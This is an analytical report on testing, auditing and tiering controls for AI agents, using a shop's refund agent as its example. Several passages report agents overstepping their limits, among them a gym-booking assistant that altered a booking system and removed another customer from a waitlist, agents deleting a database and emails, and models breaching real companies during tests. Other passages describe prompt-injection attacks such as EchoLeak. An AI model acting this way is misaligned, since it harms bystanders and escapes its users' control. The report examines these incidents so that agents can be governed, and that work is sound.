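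An audit of controls checks what the shop does in practice. An auditor might pick 40 refunds above $200 from the log and check that a clerk approved each one. This would expose a shop that had stopped asking for approval, but not a clerk who approves every refund without reading it. The auditor might also never consider whether $200 was a sensible limit.

In adversarial testing, outsiders try to make the agent misbehave, for instance by hiding instructions in a customer's message. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that ran 1,054 such attacks against 30 agents with tools. Roughly one in four succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4, now an old model. More succeeded when the attacker reinforced the planted instruction, so whether an agent passes depends partly on how hard the tester tries.

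Embedded evaluators work inside a company that develops models. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting them, and OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators can see things that a visiting tester would miss, such as a warning that managers decided to ignore. But they may grow friendly with the people they are checking, and confidentiality rules may limit what they can tell anyone else.

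The shop would benefit most from an adversarial test of the refund agent combined with an audit of its controls. A certificate provides the least information about the agent, although it might reassure a business customer who wants to know that the shop manages AI at all.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose an outside tester sends 300 ordinary refund requests to a copy of the agent and finds no mistakes. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence comes from setting that chance to 5%:

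(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%.

At 1,000 refunds a day, a 1% failure rate means 10 wrong refunds, five times as many as the agent really makes. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives a quick approximation of this rate.) An agent that made 5 mistakes a day would pass all 300 tests about one time in five.

More tests help, but showing that the error rate is no higher than 0.2% would take about 1,500 tests without a single failure. An agent whose true rate was exactly 0.2% would manage that only 5% of the time, so the shop's agent would almost certainly fail. Running many more tests and counting the mistakes would be more practical. If the tester found 20 mistakes in 10,000 tests, the true rate would probably be between 0.12% and 0.31%. But someone has to know the right answer to every test, and at one minute each, 10,000 answers would take a clerk 167 hours and cost the shop about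 $3,300.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real requests. In such a sample, only about 15 of the 300 would be for refunds of more than $200. Fifteen tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% on large refunds, so the tester should add more requests for large refunds and report the results for them separately.

Attackers choose their requests deliberately and can repeat them. If 300 attempts to trick the agent all fail, an attack could still work 1% of the time. Someone who tried it 100 times would then have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and could tell other people what worked. If the 300 attempts were ten ideas with small changes of wording, they are even weaker evidence that the agent resists attack.

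This problem mainly affects the language model, which can respond differently to the same request. If ordinary code in the payment system rejects a $201 refund, it will reject the next one too, until somebody changes the code or its settings. The shop may therefore learn more from a few well-chosen tests of the enforced limits than from hundreds of conversations with the agent.

### When a result stops applying

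A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. Replacing the model can change how the agent responds to every request, including those it used to handle well. A new tool gives an attacker another way in. For example, if the shop let its agent open links that customers sent, earlier tests of customers' messages would not cover instructions hidden on a website.

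A new permission can matter even if the agent behaves as before. Suppose a tester persuades a shop's agent to request a refund to a stranger's card, but the payment system blocks it, so the tester reports that no money was lost. If the shop later gives the agent permission to change the card on an order, the same trick could work.

ARC recommends reassessing an agent after every change, but this works only if the deployer learns of the change. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents, chooses the model automatically. A business that paid for a test of its Breeze agent in March might be running a different model by June without changing anything itself. The business should ask the supplier to announce model changes, or at least to record them.

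Repeating the full test after every change would be expensive. The shop could ask the tester for a set of automated test cases, then pay for new attacks once a year or after a change to the model, tools or permissions. The tester should keep some cases secret, because a developer who has seen all of them may fix those particular failures and leave similar ones unfixed.

### Tests that reached real companies

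Validation can itself cause harm. In 2026, misconfigured cyber-security tests let models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reach real companies. The outside firm Irregular ran some of these tests, so using a specialist did not ensure that they were contained.

Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the breaches dated back to April and that Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. Three models were involved, including an internal model and Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

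These tests measured hacking ability, and a test of a refund agent would be much less dangerous. But an adversarial tester still tries to make the agent do forbidden things, and if the "test copy" is connected to the real payment system, success means that real money leaves the shop. The test needs many of the same controls as the agent:

- a fake payment system and invented customers
- no route to the internet, or a short list of permitted addresses
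- a person watching who can stop the test
- an agreement on who will warn any outsider the test affects

Before the tester starts, someone should also try to reach the real payment system from inside the test environment, because an open connection is much easier to deal with at that point.

### Who chooses and pays the validator

A validator that wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Its independence depends partly on who chooses it, who pays it, who can dismiss it, and who sees its report first. If the head of customer service fills all these roles for the refund agent, the validator is outside the company but not very independent of the person whose work it is testing.

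The best evidence that this matters comes from a two-year randomised trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Plants there had to have outside auditors measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

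For the 233 plants in the treatment group, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random 20% of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

In the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

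This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can change both the audit and the audited company's behaviour. It doesn't show which part of the package had the largest effect, because every treated plant got all of it. AI validation also lacks a clear equivalent of a pollution reading. Two honest testers could attack the same refund agent and get different results, so repeat checks would be harder to interpret.

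The shop can still copy parts of the scheme. The finance director or the board could choose the tester, agree a fixed fee in advance, and receive the full report at the same time as the refund team. A second firm could repeat a random fifth of the tests. Someone with money at risk, such as the shop's insurer or card processor, would be an even better choice to pick the tester, since the shop as a whole has an interest in a good result.

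### What agent developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used general-purpose agents up to the end of 2025. It found no information about third-party testing for 23 of them, and documented third-party testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

Certificates were much more common. Of the 30 agents, 25 had at least one documented compliance standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or the security standard SOC 2. Only four had an agent-specific system card, which reports on a system's capabilities and risks. A buyer is therefore far more likely to find evidence that a supplier has good processes than evidence about how its agent behaves.

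Some outside testing is also reported in too little detail to be useful. HubSpot says that PacketLabs ran a penetration test on Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no methods or results for it. A shop could not tell whether PacketLabs had tried to manipulate the agents or had only looked for security flaws in the surrounding platform. A shop can't rely on capability benchmarks instead. Nine of the 30 agents came with benchmark results, but these measure whether an agent can do a job, and Syed and colleagues point out that they don't show how well it resists attack.

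The Index measures disclosure, and some developers may test their agents without saying so. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests themselves. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Eighteen agents also had a bug bounty or another way for outsiders to report security flaws, but this kind of outside scrutiny depends on someone choosing to look.

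The sample excludes agents that a company builds for its own use and agents that do only one kind of job, so the refund agent would not qualify. The finding about platforms for building business agents is more relevant to the shop. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product of the platform, which cannot foresee how each customer will use it, and the customer, who cannot inspect the underlying model. Even an excellent test by the supplier would not cover the shop's own instructions and payment limits, so the shop has to arrange that test itself.

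### Laws on outside checks

Most of the new audit rules apply to developers of the largest models. The strictest is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It covers "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect over 200 to do so by 2030.

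From 2028, these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

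The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act bars them from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result, which removes the most obvious conflicts of interest. But a developer can hire a different auditor the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient. Random assignment of auditors removed that reason in Gujarat. The Illinois audit checks whether a developer follows its plan, but the developer sets many of the plan's thresholds, so a company with undemanding thresholds could pass.

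California has started by regulating auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law must register from 2029. Auditors may not check their own work, and anyone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the past 12 months may not take part. Each report must describe the audit's limitations, including any gaps in the evidence. This reporting rule would be good for private tests too, because a buyer could then see that a test's 300 requests included only 15 large refunds.

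An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them only during the audit, so an auditor could write a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

AB 1405 does not require any company to have an audit. Its companion law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary scheme in which independent organisations assess AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 "is going to be the year of the AI audit". For now, independent testing is optional for businesses, CIO Dive notes.

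The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system. An outside body takes part in assessing some biometric systems and some products, including many medical devices. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, and a deployer that makes such a change can become subject to the provider's duties.

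The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce the agreement.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Outside check | Effect on the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest frontier developers | Yearly audit from 2028 | None directly; it can read its supplier's redacted report |
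| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | None required; auditors must register from 2029 | It must use a registered auditor for such an audit |
| California SB 813 | Anyone who volunteers | Assessment by an approved organisation | Optional |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Only for some systems | Probably none |
| White House accord | Six companies | External auditor, by agreement | None |

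An ordinary deployer therefore has little legal reason to have its agent validated. If it adopts ARC's high tier, it does so by choice or because a customer or insurer insists. These laws also don't show whether the checks work. Syed and colleagues sensibly treat legislation as evidence only of what it requires, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

### Reporting incidents

Reporting to regulators can't stop the refund agent or recover a payment. It is mainly useful because it can warn others who use the same model or whose systems have the same weakness. It also makes an embarrassing failure harder to hide.

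The duties in US state law again fall on frontier developers. In Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Levi and colleagues note that New York also allows 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. The Illinois list covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), catastrophic harm, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. OpenAI's Medicare breach would probably not have counted unless the agent had used deception of that kind. The reporting period also starts only when the developer realises what has happened, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time.

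Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents within 15 days, and sooner for deaths or major disruption to critical infrastructure. Deployers must report these incidents to the provider and the authorities. The refund agent probably falls outside these rules too.

Data protection law is more likely to apply to the shop. If the agent sent one customer's address and order history to another, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation could require the shop to tell its data regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak. The duty depends on the risk to the people affected, and it applies whether an agent or a clerk made the mistake.

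A shop whose AI agent issues a wrong refund may have no obvious place to report it if no personal data was exposed. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. ARC does not tell deployers to report to regulators. The shop might do more good by telling the model's supplier, which could warn other customers or fix the fault. Illinois will also take reports from the public, but only about critical safety incidents, and will publish them only in anonymous, combined form.

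The shop should decide in advance which events it will report, who will report them, and to whom. It should also check that the addresses work, since OpenAI's warning about Medicare sat unread for almost 36 hours. Even an honest company can run short of time, because leaving a data leak from Friday evening until Monday morning uses up most of the 72 hours allowed for reporting it.

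## Whether matching controls to tiers reduces harm

The shop could buy every control in ARC's high tier without learning whether the tiers are useful. A tier scheme reduces harm at a reasonable cost only if the individual controls work, the tiers predict which agents will do harm, and giving each tier its own controls prevents more harm than spreading the same money and attention evenly across all agents.

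Nearly all the evidence is about individual controls, and some of it is encouraging. *AIR* (2026), for example, tested a system that writes guardrail rules after each incident. Over three rounds of the same 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0, though repeating the tasks made it easier to avoid known mistakes.

No published study appears to have tested whether tiers predict harm from AI agents, or whether matched controls beat uniform ones at equal cost.

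### When tiers would help

The value of matching controls to tiers depends on how accurate the risk labels are. Suppose a company has 100 agents that cause 100 incidents a year, and its staff have 1,000 hours in that year to oversee them. Assume that 10 hours of oversight prevents 30% of an agent's incidents. Dividing the hours equally would then prevent 30 incidents a year.

The company could instead put 10 agents in a high tier with 55 hours each and leave the other 90 with 5 hours each, which also takes 1,000 hours. Assume that 55 hours prevents 60% of an agent's incidents and 5 hours prevents 20%. If the high-tier agents cause a share *h* of all incidents, the number prevented is

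60*h* + 20(1 − *h*) = 20 + 40*h*.

This is more than 30 only if *h* is above 25%. If the high tier causes 80 of the 100 incidents, the tiers prevent 52, compared with 30 when every agent is treated alike. But if the labels are no better than picking 10 agents at random, the tiers prevent only 24, and the company would have been better off without them.

Accurate tier labels are also not enough to reduce harm, because the added review may be ineffective. If the extra hours went to reviewers who approve everything, 55 hours of review might prevent no more incidents than 10 hours did. The tiered controls would then prevent 28 incidents, even if the high tier caused 80.

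An extra hour of oversight may therefore help more on a less risky agent than on the riskiest one. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes this point about checking AI answers when only some can be reviewed. Its 200-item pilot compared ranking answers by risk alone with ranking them by both risk and how much a review could fix, and each ranking did better on some measures. At the shop, a clerk might do more good by reviewing moderately risky refunds with clear evidence than very risky ones where nobody can tell whether the customer is lying.

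### Figures that look like answers

Two web pages give unverified figures that would settle much of this question if they were sound. The Thinking Company's *Governance Frameworks for Autonomous AI Agents* credits Anthropic with data showing that organisations with tiered authorisation have 76% fewer agent safety incidents than those that treat agents as either autonomous or not. Rework's *The Risk Gradient Across AI Patterns* credits Deloitte with the finding that uniform governance triples compliance overhead. Neither page links to an original source, and a search found no Anthropic or Deloitte publication with either figure.

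Even if the 76% figure is accurate, the tiers might not be the cause. Companies choose whether to adopt them, and those that do may also have more security staff or less dangerous agents. Surveys of deployers have the same problem. CIO Dive mentions an EY survey in which more than three in five businesses reported losses related to AI risks, but we can't infer the effect of tiers from such a figure without comparing similar companies with and without them. IT-Online reports that Gartner expects 40% of enterprises to demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027, but this is a forecast, not an observed outcome.

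Other figures come from simulations. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, 2026) modelled hospitals that use many agents and found 56–63% fewer incidents under its proposed governance framework than under no governance. That result depends on what the model assumes about how well governance works. The study also doesn't compare matched controls with uniform ones. *AgentStripes* (2026), a review of schemes for grading agents and organisations, notes that the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model has also been validated only by simulation.

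Real deployments may not yet differ enough in governance to show whether better-governed agents do less harm. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) scored 35 public deployments on their own scale of governance maturity, and all 35 fell into the lowest band.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a benchmark experiment, is the closest thing to a direct comparison. It set limits on the separate fields of an agent's tool calls, which for a refund might be the amount and the recipient. With one overall limit, either violations exceeded the 1% target or useful work fell sharply. Separate limits for different kinds of field met the target and preserved some of the useful work.

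In familiar conditions, however, the method scored only 9.9% for useful work when it abstained from doubtful actions, while a simpler threshold for each field scored 27.2% at similar safety. The experiment gives some support for treating risky parts of an action more strictly, but it did not sort agents into tiers.

### The gym-booking assistant

One way to test the labels is to apply them to agents that have already caused harm. In August 2026, Australian news media reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), it also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this kind of behaviour specification gaming, or achieving the stated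 goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

ARC is meant for in-house agents, but an assessor can apply its rubric to a consumer's assistant. The news account doesn't describe the assistant's setup, so the scores below are guesses at what an assessor might have chosen before the incident.

| Score | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| 3 | System reach and data egress, because it uses an outside company's website |
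| 2 | Autonomy, temporal coupling, action authority, persistence and data sensitivity |
| 1 | Decision scope, blast radius, reversibility, control authority and aggregation risk |

The assistant's total is 21, one less than the refund agent's, and its two 3s put it in the high tier. Any assistant that books a restaurant table online would get the same two 3s, so this result is less of a success for ARC than it seems.

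The assessor would probably have missed what went wrong. A score of 1 for blast radius seems reasonable for an assistant that works for one person, and so does a 1 for reversibility when most bookings can be cancelled. With hindsight, both should be 3, because the assistant harmed a member of the public and could not reverse the harm. The total would rise to 25, but the tier would stay the same.

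The Directorate advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Booking a gym class sounds like such a task, so a careful user could have followed this advice and still had the same result. The Directorate also recommends having a person review and approve an agent's actions, which might have helped if the approval request had made clear that another customer would lose a place.

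The most useful control would probably have been in the gym's software, which should not have let one customer's assistant change another customer's place on the waiting list. The user could not have set that control, and assigning the assistant to a risk tier doesn't add controls to the websites it visits.

### Four more incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public reports about agents, including reports on Replit's deleted database and on EchoLeak, a June 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send data to an outsider without the user clicking on the email. The researchers documented no harm to customers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions another well-known case, in which Meta's alignment director watched her OpenClaw assistant delete all her emails.

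The table gives the tier each agent would plausibly have had, along with the gym assistant for comparison.

| Incident | ARC tier | Gartner level | Control that was missing or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym booking | High | 4, if nobody approved its actions | A limit on changing other customers' entries |
| Replit | High, because it could reach a live database | 4 | Separation of live data from development |
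| OpenClaw emails | High, if it had long-term memory or could delete permanently | 4 | Enforced approval before deletion |
| EchoLeak | Medium or high, depending on how the assessor scored data egress | 1 or 2, because it read and advised | A limit on where data could go |
| Hugging Face | High | 4 | Isolation, and the response to early alerts |

ARC puts at least four of the five incidents in its high tier. But its rule also puts 99.2% of all possible profiles there, so it would put most incidents from almost any list in that tier. Gartner's levels separate agents more clearly, but they would have assigned light controls to Copilot, which could leak data even though it had no permission to change any.

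A high tier might not have made much difference at OpenAI either, because the company already had isolation and monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. Checking only whether those controls existed would have missed the gaps in the isolation and the misjudged alerts.

Telukunta and colleagues report that 82% of the documented failures they examined involved more than one of four layers: the individual agent, groups of agents, the people supervising them, and the running of a whole fleet. The table names one missing control for each incident, which may therefore be too simple.

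It is also easier to judge afterwards what would have prevented an incident than to prevent one. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026), which argues for layered controls, examined 52 incidents and judged that such controls would have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11. Its main selection rules required that a system had claimed its output was correct or complete when known facts contradicted that claim. Checking outputs against facts is a good way to catch such cases, so the sample probably favours the controls it was used to assess.

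A fairer test of the labels would mix these agents with similar ones that had caused no known harm. Assessors would score all of them from descriptions written before any incident, without knowing which were which. If 45 of 50 harmful agents and 40 of 50 harmless ones landed in the high tier, the odds of a high-tier label would be

(45 ÷ 5) ÷ (40 ÷ 10) = 2.25

times as great for the harmful agents. With only 100 agents, however, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 7, so the labels might be useless or very good. A convincing study would need several hundred agents.

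### Why incident lists cannot give rates

A list of incidents leaves out the agents that worked properly. Ten incidents among high-tier agents would be alarming if those agents had done 1,000 tasks and reassuring if they had done a billion.

Incident lists can also show patterns unrelated to how safe the agents are. Kumar and colleagues looked at 336 records in which a generative AI agent had acted. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records for assistants and 54% of those for fully autonomous systems, which seems to support using autonomy to set tiers. The last two columns of the table split the same records into events in ordinary use and weaknesses found by researchers.

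| Autonomy shown in the event | Records with real harm | Among attacks and failures in use | Among research demonstrations and reported weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval before actions | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Most of the difference disappears after the split. Attacks and failures in use usually involved harm at every level of autonomy, while demonstrations and reported weaknesses almost never did. Fully autonomous systems have a high overall share because more of their records describe events in use. Autonomy may still make agents more dangerous, but this registry can't establish that, and Kumar and colleagues say so themselves. (Their employer sells agent-security products, which they disclose as a conflict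 of interest.)

Controls are even harder to judge from public reports. The sources for 390 of the 487 records contain no information on how the controls performed, and news outlets rarely cover a control that works. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collected 695 incidents from two public databases and excluded cases in which the agent caused no failure or harm. This exclusion makes sense for a study of how agents fail, but it removes the cases in which a control prevented the harm.

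Official risk classes don't solve this problem. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators and the Commission set the Act's risk levels by assessing risk in the abstract. *RiskNet* (2026) applies those levels to incidents from news reports, but a label chosen after the harm can't show that anyone would have predicted it.

### Agents with the same label can behave very differently

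Tests with a known number of runs give much better information about rates. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) counted how often six AI assistant setups contacted people without permission during email tasks. The assistant Fo did so in 3 of 57 runs (5%), while one built on the model GLM 5.3 Flash did so in 29 of 59 (49%).

If these assistants had the same tools and permissions, they would probably all get the same ARC score, because ARC doesn't factor in error rates. Their tier would then not reflect a ninefold difference in one kind of harm. Two of the setups differed only in whether Fo had its guardrails. Unauthorised contact occurred in 6 of 58 runs without the guardrails and 3 of 57 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

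A scheme could use an agent's record to adjust its tier. The Thinking Company suggests giving an agent more autonomy after 30 days with an error rate below 2%, and less if the rate exceeds 5%. This uses information that ARC does not use, but the thresholds would be too loose for the shop, whose agent could make 19 wrong refunds a day, nearly ten times the present number, and still be given more autonomy.

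### What medical devices show

Medical regulators have used risk tiers for much longer, and they know how many devices they have approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts tongue depressors in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and implantable pacemakers in Class III. Most Class I devices need no formal testing. Class II devices usually go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence that they are safe and effective.

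*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011), by Zuckerman and colleagues, examined 113 device recalls from 2005 to 2009 that involved a risk of serious health problems or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had been cleared through 510(k), 21 (19%) had premarket approval and 8 (7%) were exempt from review. The study concluded that the system needed reform to keep patients safe.

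The objection is that far more devices go through 510(k), so that route would probably have more recalls even if each of its devices were safer. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed every device that entered the market by either route between 2008 and 2017.

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
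| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Recalled for the most serious risks | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

The 510(k) devices made up 97% of those recalled. But after allowing for time on the market, a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely to be recalled at any given time, and 7.3 times as likely to have one of the most serious recalls. If low-tier agents greatly outnumbered high-tier ones, an incident database could likewise show more incidents among low-tier agents even if each high-tier agent was more likely to have one.

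The choice of what to count can even reverse a study's result. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* cites a study by Day and colleagues in which orthopaedic devices cleared through 510(k) were recalled 11.5 times more often than those with premarket approval. Dubin and colleagues suspect that Day's study counted approved modifications as separate devices, which would make the recall rate for devices with premarket approval look much lower. Similarly, if a study of agents counted every model update as a new agent, the agents updated most often would appear safer.

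The FDA's classes seem to predict recalls, but this doesn't mean strict review made devices worse. Pacemakers are more dangerous than wheelchairs to begin with, and they might have failed more often without clinical trials. High-risk devices also get more follow-up studies, which may uncover more faults. Incident counts for high-tier agents would be inflated in a similar way, since continuous monitoring finds incidents that a monthly check would miss.

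A single tier can contain groups with very different risks. In the same data, 16.1% of radiology devices cleared through the 510(k) route were recalled, compared with 2.6% of physical medicine devices. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) later found a recall rate of 6.2% for plastic surgery devices cleared through the same route.

Devices did not always get the controls their class required either. According to the review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, 13 of the 80 devices in Zuckerman's study that used 510(k), the lighter process, were in Class III, which is supposed to get the stricter review. Between 2003 and 2007, the FDA cleared 228 Class III submissions through 510(k). Anyone studying risk tiers for agents should record which controls each agent actually had, because they may differ from those its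 tier requires.

Agents are harder to study than devices because they can change every month and deployers usually choose the tier themselves. No regulator keeps a list of every agent, so nobody knows the total number needed to calculate a rate of harm. But an agent can complete thousands of tasks in a week, which makes experiments much easier to run.

### The missing study

The most direct test would take several hundred agents from a number of companies, have assessors assign each agent a risk tier, and then randomly divide the agents into two groups. Agents in one group would get controls matched to their tiers. Agents in the other would all get the same controls, with total spending on staff time and software equal across the two groups.

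Researchers would then compare harm per task, weighted by severity. They should also count lost work, because a control can prevent harm by stopping the agent from doing its job. *AgentGuard* (2026) counted lost work for a coding agent with added guardrails and found that 55 of 300 runs lost useful work. At the shop, lost work would include honest refund requests that a clerk refused or delayed.

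The study's researchers would have to look equally hard for harm in both groups. An outside team could check the same number of randomly chosen tasks from each agent, without knowing which controls the agent had. Otherwise, the group with better monitoring might look more dangerous because the monitoring caught more of its mistakes.

A third group could test whether the tier labels add anything beyond the controls themselves. Its agents would receive the same mix of controls as the matched group, but assigned at random, so some low-tier agents would get the strictest controls and some high-tier agents the lightest. If this group did as well as the matched one, the labels would be adding nothing. For safety, all agents should keep a basic set of limits and an off switch, and only the extra controls should be randomized.

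The number of tasks depends on how rare the harm is. To detect a fall from 2 incidents per 1,000 tasks to 1, with an 80% chance of finding a real difference and a 5% chance of a false positive, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.001 × 0.999) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 23,500 tasks.

The shop's agent handles that many refunds in 24 days, so a trial with two groups would take 47 days. The calculation assumes that tasks are independent, but mistakes by the same agent often have the same cause. If each agent did 1,000 tasks and the correlation between them were only 0.01, each group would need about 11 times as many tasks, or roughly 258,000 from 258 agents.

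Rare disasters are much harder to study. Detecting a fall from 2 disasters to 1 per 100,000 tasks would take about 2.4 million independent tasks per group, or around 13 years of tasks at the shop. Researchers would need to pool data from many deployers, or count warning signs such as blocked payments to strangers. Those signs would be useful only if fewer of them meant fewer disasters.

The shop could run a smaller version by tiering refunds instead of agents. On randomly chosen days, its clerk would check the 50 refunds above $200, and on other days 50 refunds picked at random. Both kinds of day would cost about the same, and the shop could compare how much money it lost on each. But large mistakes happen only once every ten days, so the trial would probably take well over a year to give a clear answer.

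Companies that don't want to withhold controls from anyone could introduce them in stages. *FIRE* (2026) describes guardrails added step by step to experiments connected to live software. It compares the burden of failures before and after the rollout, but presents the difference as an observed result, not as proof that the guardrails reduced the underlying fault rate. Something else, such as a better model, might have changed at the same time.

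Switching teams in random order would reduce this problem. A company with 24 teams could draw lots to decide which four switch from uniform to tiered controls each month. It could then compare teams that had switched with teams still waiting, and a model update that reached everyone in the same month would affect both groups. Every team would have the new controls within six months, but the company would have to keep to the random order even for the agents that worried it most.
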